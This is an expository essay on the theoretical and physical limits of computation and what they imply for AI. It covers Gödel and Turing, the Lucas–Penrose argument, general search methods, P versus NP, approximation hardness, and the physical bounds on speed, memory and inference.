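A machine may also answer most of the questions in an undecidable class. Any halting test must fail on infinitely many cases, because a programmer could correct a finite number of failures with a list of exceptions. But these failures can still be rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only ten of them from 1 to a billion.

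Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is decidable for them in principle. If a running program's state fits into 1,000 bits, the program has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Once it has run for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will never stop. This test is impractical because no computer could run for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

A test can avoid all wrong answers if it is allowed to return "unknown". For example, it could run a program for a million steps and return "stops" if the program finishes, "never stops" if the program repeats an earlier state, and "unknown" otherwise. Programmers use tests like this to look for errors in software.

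However, for any such test, we can write a program that it cannot classify. We change `contrary` so that it runs forever if the test returns "stops" and stops if the test returns anything else, then run it on its own text. A test that never errs cannot return "stops", because `contrary` would then run forever. It cannot return "never stops" either, because `contrary` would then stop. It must therefore return "unknown", which makes `contrary` stop. Anyone who knows that the test never errs can conclude that `contrary` stops, although the test itself could not establish this.

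### Lucas, Penrose and the human mind

Some philosophers have argued that this kind of insight sets people apart from machines. Lucas (1961) gave the best-known early version of the argument in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. A machine that produces arithmetical truths follows definite rules, so what it can produce corresponds to the theorems of some formal system. If the system is consistent, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind.

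Lucas described the dispute as a game. A mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, moves first by specifying a machine, and Lucas looks for a truth it cannot produce. The mechanist may add this truth, called a Gödel sentence, to the machine, but the improved machine has a new one. Even a machine that adds Gödel sentences automatically must follow some rule, and one can construct a further sentence that the rule misses. Turing had objected that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied that he did not have to beat them all, because if the mind were a machine, it would be one particular machine.

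The standard reply, which goes back to Putnam in 1960, is that a person can see only that the Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent. The machine can prove this too, since Gödel's second theorem depends on carrying out the same argument within the system. To assert the sentence outright, the person must know that the system is consistent. People may know this about some simple systems, but Lucas's argument requires them to know it about any system that might describe their own reasoning. Even experts misjudge much simpler systems. In 1932 Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to Church's own system, which Kleene and Rosser later proved inconsistent.

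Lucas had anticipated the objection. He granted that people contradict themselves, but called their inconsistencies "mistakes rather than set policies". People withdraw a claim when they notice that it contradicts another, whereas one could derive any statement from a truly inconsistent system. He also argued that people must assume their own consistency if they are to think, but a necessary assumption can still be false. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) attributes to Turing the suggestion that the obvious way for an intelligent machine to get round Gödel's theorem is to give up consistency. Such a machine could make mistakes and correct them, much as mathematicians do. Lucas thought one could still construct a Gödel sentence for a self-correcting machine, but a person would again have to know that the machine's corrected output was consistent to see that the sentence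 was true.

The physicist Roger Penrose offered a different version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out. Suppose a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows her reasoning is sound, meaning it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which consists of F plus the statement that F captures her reasoning. She can therefore conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But she has used nothing beyond F′ to reach this conclusion, and a sound F′ cannot contain a proof of its own Gödel sentence. So no formal system captures all of her reasoning.

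This argument requires her to know that her own reasoning is sound, though not to examine a complicated system and find it consistent. The philosopher David Chalmers considered this the argument's most vulnerable step and argued that claiming such knowledge leads to a contradiction. Another critic, Drew McDermott, pointed to Alfred Kempe's supposed proof of the four-colour theorem, which was published in 1879 and which nobody refuted until 1890. Penrose answered that he meant only "unassailable" truths, not correctable errors, but McDermott found the term too vague. Kempe's proof presumably seemed unassailable to those who accepted it, so a feeling of certainty is not enough to identify the sound part of someone's reasoning.

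Most philosophers and logicians find these arguments unconvincing but disagree about what is wrong with them, according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019). Artemov (2026) offers an unusual diagnosis in *Provability of Consistency*, rejecting the common view that a formal system cannot verify its own consistency. He describes a procedure that takes any derivation in Peano arithmetic and constructs a proof that the derivation does not end in a contradiction. Peano arithmetic also proves that the procedure always works. Artemov accepts Gödel's second theorem but argues that the formula Gödel showed to be unprovable is stronger than consistency as Hilbert understood it. If he is right, Lucas can no longer claim that only minds can establish their own consistency. Logicians who take Gödel's formula to express consistency will not be persuaded, since that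 formula remains unprovable in the system, but the standard reply to Lucas holds whether or not Artemov is right.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right that people can outdo each machine on some question, it would not follow that people could answer every question in an undecidable class. Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable. He favoured the first option, but on the philosophical ground that reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person might be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. If people are Turing machines, their minds have always been subject to the limits that Gödel, Turing and Rice discovered, and they have produced all of existing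 mathematics despite those limits.

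## From 1956: one search method for every problem

Turing proved that no program can answer every question of certain kinds. But if someone can check the answer to a question, a machine can find it by trying each candidate in turn, though this can take too long. From the 1950s onwards, researchers looked for a single method that could answer such questions without trying every candidate.

By 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had written a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. The program worked only on logic. In 1957 they began the General Problem Solver, which kept its method of search separate from the facts about any one subject.

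### The General Problem Solver

A user described a problem to the program by giving it a starting situation, a goal and a list of allowed moves. The user also supplied a table showing which moves reduce which differences between a situation and the goal, and ranked the differences by importance. The program then applied means-ends analysis. It looked for the most important difference between the current situation and the goal, and chose a move that would reduce it. If something blocked the move, removing the obstacle became a new goal, and the program applied the same method to that goal.

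The Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles it solved, illustrates the method. Three discs sit on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to peg C, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Means-ends analysis solves the puzzle as follows.

1. The large disc is on A and belongs on C, but the other two are on top of it. The new goal is to move the medium disc to B.
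2. The small disc is on top of the medium one. The new goal is to move the small disc to C, out of the way.
3. Nothing blocks that move, so the program makes it, and then moves the medium disc to B.
4. The large disc still cannot go to C, because the small disc is there. The program moves the small disc to B and the large disc to C.
5. The medium disc now belongs on C, with the small disc on top of it. The program moves the small disc to A, the medium disc to C and the small disc to C.

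This takes seven moves, the fewest possible. With ten discs the puzzle has 59,049 positions, and the same reasoning solves it in 1,023 moves without a mistake.

By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had got the program to handle eleven kinds of problem, including measuring water with jugs, parsing simple sentences and doing some integrals. In 1957 Simon had predicted that the range of problems such machines could handle would soon be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes the remark as a forerunner of current claims about AI.

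The program never got beyond small puzzles and textbook exercises. A person had to write a new table of differences for each problem, and that table contained much of the insight needed to solve it. For the Tower of Hanoi, a ranking of the discs by size is most of what the program needs. Other problems have no ranking that works so well. Solving a Rubik's Cube one layer at a time requires repeatedly disturbing the finished layer to make progress on the rest, so a program that never undoes a completed step gets stuck. Without a good ranking, the program had to try alternatives, and the number of possible sequences of moves grows exponentially with their length.

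### Knowledge against method

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, concluded that a problem solver needs knowledge of its subject more than a clever general method. From 1965 he worked at Stanford on DENDRAL, a program that identified molecules from a chemical formula and a mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments that a molecule breaks into. A formula can fit a huge number of molecules. There are 75 ways to join the atoms of C₁₀H₂₂, 366,319 for C₂₀H₄₂ and more than four billion for C₃₀H₆₂.

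DENDRAL worked because chemists had given it rules about how molecules break. For example, a ketone tends to split next to its carbon–oxygen double bond, so certain fragments suggest where that bond is. The program could then skip every structure that put the bond elsewhere. It matched expert chemists on a few families of molecules but could do nothing else. Feigenbaum later called this reliance on specialist knowledge the knowledge principle. It favours the view that intelligence is a large collection of narrow skills over the unity claim.

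James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reached a similar verdict in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. He blamed the field's disappointments largely on the "combinatorial explosion", the multiplication of possibilities as problems grow. He thought programs that did well succeeded because people had built in what they knew about the subject. Funding for AI research in Britain fell sharply afterwards. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, protested that AI researchers had recognised the explosion from the beginning. Means-ends analysis was indeed an attempt to avoid it, but nobody at the time had a general method that succeeded.

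### Gödel's letter, P and NP

Gödel had already asked whether such a method could exist. In March 1956 he wrote to von Neumann about a bounded version of the *Entscheidungsproblem*. No machine can determine, for every formula, whether it has a proof, but a machine can determine whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every string up to that length. Gödel wanted to know how quickly the number of steps must grow with n when the machine uses the best possible method.

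He wrote that if it grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. The mathematician would choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

Computer scientists now treat Gödel's question as part of a more general one. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a "yes" always has supporting evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Suppose a college wants to fit 50 exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are 3⁵⁰ possible timetables, or about 7 × 10²³. But a program can check a proposed timetable by looking at no more than 1,225 pairs of exams, so the question "Is there a valid timetable?" is in NP. Every question in P is also in NP. The P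 versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same.

In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that a single problem, satisfiability, is as hard as anything in NP, and Leonid Levin found the same thing independently in the Soviet Union. A satisfiability problem is a list of conditions on statements that may each be true or false, and the task is to find whether any combination of true and false meets them all. The timetable can easily be written this way using 150 statements, one for each exam and slot, such as "chemistry is in slot 1". One set of conditions requires each exam to be in slot 1, slot 2 or slot 3. Another requires clashing exams to be in different slots. If chemistry and physics clash, for example, one condition is that chemistry is not in slot 1 or physics is not in slot 1. The college has a valid timetable exactly when some combination meets all the conditions.

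Each condition here has at most three alternatives, so this is an example of 3-SAT. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, describes 3-SAT as the prototype from which computer scientists derive the other problems of this kind. Cook showed that a program can quickly translate any question in NP into conditions like these.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Fitting exams into three slots is NP-complete, because any 3-SAT problem can be turned into a timetabling problem of this kind. If P equals NP, a fast timetabling program could also be used to find proofs, and Gödel's machine would be possible in principle.

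Most researchers think P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) notes that mathematicians have proved three barriers, each of which rules out a whole family of approaches. AI systems have recently settled an algebraic relative of the problem, which researchers had regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP since the 1970s. It concerns the permanent of an n × n grid of numbers, which is a sum of products, each taking one number from every row and every column. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half the products, and a computer can work it out quickly. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day in November 2026 that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent must grow faster than every polynomial.

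### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Levin also described a search method that works for every checkable question. It runs all possible programs at once and checks whatever they output. It needs only a way to check answers, with no table of differences or knowledge of the subject.

The method divides the computer's time so that short programs get most of it. A program l bits long gets 2⁻ˡ of the time. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than 1. If the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, they would get a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth.

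The search proceeds in phases. In phase k, it runs every program of at most k bits from the start, giving a program of l bits 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps. A three-bit program gets one step in phase 3, two steps in phase 4 and four steps in phase 5. The search checks every output and stops at the first correct answer. If the question is to find a divisor of 8,633, the search may stop at a program that tries each number in turn, or at one that prints 89.

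Suppose the best program for a question is l bits long and needs t steps, including the check. The search finishes running this program after about 2ˡ × t steps in total. For a 50-bit program that needs a million steps, the total is 2⁵⁰ × 10⁶, or about 10²¹ steps. The time below assumes a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second.

| Length of program | Steps needed by the search | Time |
|---|---|---|
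| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 19 minutes |
| 70 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 37 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 40 billion years |
| 200 bits | 1.6 × 10⁶⁶ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ years |

Fifty bits is about six characters of ordinary text, and few useful programs are that short. Faster hardware can't help much either, because each extra bit doubles the computation needed and hardware speed has physical limits.

The factor 2ˡ depends on the program and stays the same however large the question becomes. Theorists who study growth usually ignore fixed factors, and by their standards Levin's search is as good as the best program for any checkable question. If P equals NP, then some program finds valid timetables in polynomial time, and Levin's search would already do the same without anyone knowing that program, though too slowly to be useful. When a question has no answer, the search never stops.

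Levin's search will find an answer to any checkable question that has one. Its description fits on a page, so this kind of generality is easy to achieve. The method is formally defined and computable, but it takes too long to be feasible.

The formula also helps explain why Feigenbaum was right about knowledge. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a routine for predicting how molecules break takes 40 bits, and a programmer adds it to the language as a 10-bit command. Every program that uses the routine once becomes 30 bits shorter, and the search finds that program about a billion times faster. Search and knowledge can therefore work together, and the 1970s argument over which matters more was about how much of each a program needs.

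### Hutter's fastest algorithm

In 2002 Hutter published *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, a title that is accurate in a technical sense. Its method has a much smaller factor and also works on questions whose answers can't be checked quickly. The user supplies any program that solves the problem correctly, however slow, and the method looks for a faster program that provably gives the same results.

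It divides its time among three tasks. The first is to list all the proofs in a formal system and pick out those that show that some program always gives the same output as the user's program within a stated time. The second is to calculate these time limits for the given input and keep track of the program with the lowest. The third is to run that program. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) points out that the main idea is to search through proofs, whereas Levin searched through programs.

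For any program with a proof of this kind, Hutter's method needs at most

5·t(x) + d·(time to calculate t(x)) + c

steps on input x, where t(x) is the program's proven time limit, and d and c are numbers that depend on the program and stay fixed as x changes. If the limit is quick to calculate, the method takes at most about five times as long as the program on large inputs. This holds for every such program at once, which matters because some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and faster ones.

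Multiplication is an example. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists, among the AI discoveries of October 2026, a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than n log n steps. The method taught in school takes about n². Given the school method in 2002, Hutter's algorithm would have come within a factor of five of the new method's speed on large enough numbers, provided that the formal system contains the necessary proofs.

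"Large enough" can mean extremely large, because the number c includes the time needed to find the proof, which roughly doubles with every bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, c exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. Hutter removed the large factor from Levin's formula but added an enormous fixed delay.

### Does exponential search rule out superintelligence?

Some critics have concluded that no machine could be much more capable than people, because people already face the same explosion. Pinker has made a related remark about the search for theories. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out the objection before attacking it. According to the objection, most tasks that matter belong to hard classes such as NP, and agents can solve only small instances of them. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, gain only slightly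 more, and have little effect in the long run.

The arithmetic behind this is sound. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the best methods with a guaranteed running time take about 2ⁿ steps for n cities. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

Gwern replies that these guarantees cover the worst possible arrangement of cities, which a shipping company never faces. People have found the provably shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. Solvers can also handle large satisfiability problems. One solved a satellite planning problem, translated into almost 20 million statements and 70 million conditions, in 14.5 seconds.

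Protein folding is another case. The writer Ramez Naam, whose version of the objection Gwern quotes, gave it as an example of a problem that can be exponentially hard. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately. Real proteins have evolved to fold reliably, which makes them unlike the worst cases of the problem.

People can sometimes avoid a hard problem. A warehouse robot may see worse than a human worker, but the owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow. A slightly better solution can also make a big difference when agents compete. Gwern calculates that the best chess program of 2016 would have beaten Magnus Carlsen, the world champion, in about 94% of games and 99.8% of five-game matches.

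*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dated from 1859. The proof counts strongly against Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who had argued that people who work on computationally hard mathematics need never fear for lack of work. Searching for proofs is the task in Gödel's letter, and if P differs from NP, no machine can do it quickly in every case, but that did not prevent a machine from finding this proof.

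Even the word "exponential" needs care, because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. Many researchers had believed this hypothesis, which holds that the time to solve 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for n statements and some fixed c above zero. Fortnow explains that the exponent in OpenAI's method is roughly n × log log n / √(log n), which grows a little more slowly than n. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, notes that a simpler refutation appeared within a month.

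The refutation has no practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method still tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ statements and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT produces too many statements. As with Levin's search, a result about growth may not apply to any problem small enough to exist. This also weakens the objection, which infers practical limits from growth.

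Complexity can still matter. A commenter on Gwern's essay *Complexity no bar to AI* calls complexity a decent guide to real difficulty, especially when it is measured for approximate answers to average cases. Encryption relies on problems that its designers chose because their typical cases are hard. Basu and Sabin report that no AI has publicly broken a widely used modern form of encryption, and that a proof of P = NP might not give a shortcut fast enough to use.

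So if P differs from NP, the objection rules out a machine that solves every problem in NP quickly, but not one that greatly outperforms people. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that the limit would apply to brains as much as to computers, and that robots trying to defeat humanity would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

### How far approximation can help

Finding an approximate answer can be as hard as finding the best one. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns where this happens. It can be explained with a set of dials, each with k positions, and a list of rules such as "dial B must be three positions ahead of dial A". If all the rules are compatible, it is easy to satisfy them by setting one dial and working out the rest from it, trying each of the k positions for the first dial if necessary. If the best setting satisfies only 99% of the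 rules, this method fails because an error in one dial carries over to the dials worked out from it. Khot conjectured that in this case, if k is large enough, finding a setting that satisfies even 1% of the rules is NP-hard.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, along with a version that a computer had checked step by step. Aaronson reports that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the AI's construction completely new and called it "alien craziness".

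The proof implies that for a large family of problems, researchers already have the best approximation that a fast method can guarantee, unless P equals NP. One of these problems is to divide people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite sides. Tossing a coin for each person separates half the pairs on average. A method from the 1990s, based on semidefinite programming, always separates at least 87.8% of the maximum possible number of pairs. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee 88%. Moshkovitz says that OpenAI also proved limits of this kind without relying on the conjecture.

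The result for exam timetables is worse. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Dor Minzer and two of his students hurried to publish a related result before the AI proof came out. They showed that even if a valid timetable with three slots exists, finding one with ten slots, or any other fixed number, is NP-hard. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a result on the same problem among OpenAI's papers.

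These theorems limit Gwern's point about approximation but don't refute it. They concern what a method can guarantee on every possible input, and a fast method may still do much better than 87.8% on the rivalries in an actual school. Some problems also have no such threshold. When distances are those on an ordinary map, for example, fast methods can find a travelling salesman a route as close to the shortest as anyone likes.

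### An argument against learning human-like intelligence

van Rooij and colleagues use complexity theory against a particular way of building a machine, which is to train it on examples of human behaviour. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with perfect data and any learning method, present or future. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She must find a program, below a given size, that chooses a human-like action more often than chance would. She doesn't have to succeed every time, and the program need only beat chance by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex.

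Their theorem states that no method can do this in polynomial time. The proof relies on an artificial problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. In this problem, a source produces pairs, each made up of a string of bits and a label, 0 or 1. The task is to tell which of two cases holds: either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing.

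If Ingenia had a fast learning method, someone could run it on examples from Hirahara's source and test the resulting program on fresh examples. The labels are predictable if the program beats chance, and almost certainly not if repeated attempts all fail. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible unless fast methods that use randomness can solve every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method cannot exist, and that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys" that only appear human-like.

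*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The proof requires a learning method that works on any source of examples a fast program could produce, including Hirahara's artificial ones, but Ingenia needs only a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. Nobody has shown that human behaviour includes anything as hard to learn as Hirahara's worst cases.

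Guerzhoy supports this by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" throughout the argument. The mathematics does not change, but it now seems to prove that no machine can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, which machines have done since 2012. They succeeded with networks whose inductive bias suits natural images, and some other bias might suit human behaviour.

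He also compares the argument to calling a particular satisfiability problem hard because satisfiability in general is NP-complete. But a satisfiability problem is easy if each of its conditions has at most two alternatives. For instance, a college with only two exam slots can put chemistry in one and everything that clashes with chemistry in the other, then keep placing clashing exams in opposite slots.

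A defender of the theorem could answer that people can follow any algorithm, so human behaviour contains every kind of pattern, including unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy doubts this because human working memory is small. People carry out long calculations on paper, and if the data include the intermediate steps, the pattern may be much easier for a machine to learn.

Guerzhoy's reply seems to refute the proof, although, as he says, it does not show that learning human-like intelligence is feasible. A general limit on learning still holds. If the standard assumptions of complexity theory are true, no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program can produce. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that engineers could not have a machine learn human abilities such as language and reasoning one at a time and then combine them, since that would be a fast method for learning the whole.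 This argument depends on the same theorem, so it has the same gap.

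## From 1961: physical limits on speed, memory and inference

Complexity theory measures how many steps a method needs, and physics limits how many steps a machine can take and how much it can store. Exponential searches are an obstacle only because of these physical limits, which determine the largest search any possible machine could finish.

### The cost of erasing a bit

A computer has to store each bit in something physical. Landauer (1961), in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, pictured a bit as a particle in one of two valleys separated by a hill, where the left valley means 0 and the right means 1. He considered setting the bit to 1, whatever it was before. If we know the particle is on the left, we can push it over the hill and recover the energy we used by slowing it down on the far side. If we know it is on the right, we can leave it alone. But a computer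 has to apply the same push in both cases, because its circuits do not change with the data.

Without friction, no single push can bring the particle to rest in the right valley whichever valley it starts in. If one could, films of the two cases played backwards would both begin with the particle at rest in the right valley and receiving the same reversed push, yet it would end in the left valley in one film and the right valley in the other. The laws of mechanics forbid this, because the particle's starting position and speed, together with the push, determine everything that follows. The operation therefore needs friction, which turns energy into heat.

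In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd gives kT ln 2 as the minimum heat released when a bit is erased, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the world's annual energy use, about 6 × 10²⁰ joules, would be enough to erase some 2 × 10⁴¹ bits, or 2¹³⁷.

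The energy requirement applies only to operations that lose information. NOT loses none, because its output reveals its input. AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, loses information because three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0. In 1961 Landauer thought that useful computers could not avoid such operations, because a machine that kept every intermediate result would fill its memory. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid them by recording its steps, copying out the answer and then running backwards to clear the record. Landauer wrote in *Information is physical* (1991) that computing has no unavoidable minimum energy use per step. A real machine makes errors, though, and must use energy to erase them.

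### How fast matter can compute

In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no computer or living thing can process more than mc²/h bits per second, where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For one gram this is about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷, which he rounded up to 2 × 10⁴⁷. He concluded that speed alone would never solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities, and that researchers would have to find better methods.

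Bremermann assumed that measuring an energy more precisely must take longer. According to Lloyd, this misreads the uncertainty principle, which limits how quickly a system can change. Margolus and Levitin proved a sounder limit in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* in 1998. A system needs a time of at least h/4E to change into a state that can always be distinguished from the original by measurement, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy.

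The proof is short. A quantum state combines several energy levels. Suppose level n has energy Eₙ and makes up a share pₙ of the state. Its part of the state turns like a clock hand, and after time t it has turned through an angle θₙ = 2πEₙt/h. The new state is fully distinguishable from the old one only when the hands, weighted by their shares, cancel out. This means that the weighted averages of cos θₙ and sin θₙ must both be zero. For any angle θ from zero upwards,

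cos θ ≥ 1 − (2/π)(θ + sin θ).

Averaging both sides over the levels replaces θ with 2πEt/h and the cosine and sine with zero. This leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/(4E).

Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. For a long sequence of different states, the limit is half that, or about 3 × 10³³ per second for each joule. Dividing the energy among more parts does not raise the total, because each part then runs more slowly. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) refines this result by identifying every system that reaches the bound exactly. It also proves that a system cannot reach the bound if its state gives every possibility a nonzero probability.

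### How much memory fits in a region

Jacob Bekenstein, who studied black holes, found a similar limit on memory. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is h/2π. This amounts to about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for each kilogram of mass and metre of radius. A one-kilogram ball with a volume of one litre has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so it can hold no more than 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. The number is enormous but finite, which means that no finite region can contain the endless tape of a Turing machine.

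Lloyd combined these limits to describe the best possible computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass became usable energy, it would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To estimate its memory, he treated the energy as radiation filling the litre, which gives about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far below Bekenstein's limit. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second.

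Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Its memory would be at about 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if the machine made only one error in every ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Compressing the machine's kilogram of matter into a black hole would leave its speed unchanged but reduce its memory to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and the black hole would evaporate within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

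He also considers a more moderate design that leaves the matter intact. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and the forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing, the machine could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Quantum computers already store bits on single atoms and nuclei, though only in small numbers.

### What brute force could cover

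In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same reasoning to the observable universe and found that it can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since it began. *Universal Limits on Computation* calculates that because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, any computer can perform only a finite number of further operations, with a total comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past.

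The table below compares these limits with the three-slot exam timetables described earlier, whose number triples with each extra exam. The figures are based on the generous assumption that a machine can check one timetable per operation. The data centre in the first row has half a million AI chips, each performing about 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second.

| Machine | Operations | Candidates covered | Exams |
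|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centre, one year | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2⁹⁵ | 59 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, one year | 3 × 10⁴⁷ | 2¹⁵⁸ | 99 |
| One kilogram with all its energy in use, one year | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | 2¹⁹³ | 122 |
| Observable universe since it began | 10¹²⁰ | 2³⁹⁹ | 251 |

Checking every possibility for a college with 252 exams would exceed the universe's computing capacity. So would checking every version of a black-and-white picture of 20 squares by 20, which has 2⁴⁰⁰ of them. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* estimated in 2007 that all the computers ever built had performed about 10³⁰ operations. The data centre in the table would take about thirty years to perform that many, and would then have covered only about five more bits than it covers in one year.

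The same physical limits apply to Levin's universal search. In one year, the one-kilogram computer could find a program that takes a million steps to run only if the program were no longer than 173 bits. With as many operations as the universe has ever performed, the search could find such a program if it were no longer than 378 bits, or about 47 characters of text.

A quantum computer can cover more candidates with the same number of steps. In 1996 Lov Grover described a quantum method that finds one right answer among N candidates in about √N steps, using only a way to check answers. With 10¹²⁰ steps, it would cover about 2⁷⁹⁷ candidates, enough for about 500 exams. Bennett and others proved that no quantum method can do much better without knowing something about the structure of the problem. The gain is far larger for some problems whose structure helps, such as finding the divisors of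 a large number.

Grover's full gain also requires one long sequence of steps. If 100 machines share the search, they finish only ten times sooner than one would. The parts of Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would have to work mostly on their own, because each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed from one side to the other. In a year, a single sequence of 2¹⁹³ steps would cover about 2³⁸⁷ candidates. If every bit ran a separate search, the total would be nearer 2²⁸⁰.

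None of this applies to methods that avoid trying every candidate, as modern satisfiability solvers do.

### Devices inside the universe they describe

Even a machine with unlimited speed and memory could not answer every question about the world. Wolpert proved this in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) for any device that observes, predicts or remembers.

He begins with all the possible histories of the universe, each of which covers all of space and time. An inference device is something in the universe with a setup, which is how someone has prepared it, including the question it has to answer. It also has a conclusion, which is its answer, "yes" in some histories and "no" in others. The device infers a fact, such as the state of the sky at noon, if for each possible value of the fact some setup guarantees that it correctly answers "Is this the value?"

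Suppose that there were only four possible histories.

| History | Question in the setup | Device's answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will it be cloudy? | Yes | Cloudy |
| 2 | Will it be cloudy? | No | Clear |
| 3 | Will it be clear? | Yes | Clear |
| 4 | Will it be clear? | No | Cloudy |

Each question occurs in two histories, and the answer is right in both, so this device infers the state of the sky.

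The fact to be inferred could be the device's own conclusion. To infer it, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will your answer be no?" Answering "yes" would be wrong because the answer is not "no", and answering "no" would be wrong because it is. So for every device, there is at least one question that no setup guarantees it will answer correctly.

The question does not have to mention the device. Suppose the universe is deterministic and the device must answer by 11 a.m. Let S be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if the device's display shows "yes" at 11 a.m. The question "Will the universe be outside S at noon?" concerns only the physical world, but the correct answer is always the opposite of the one on the display.

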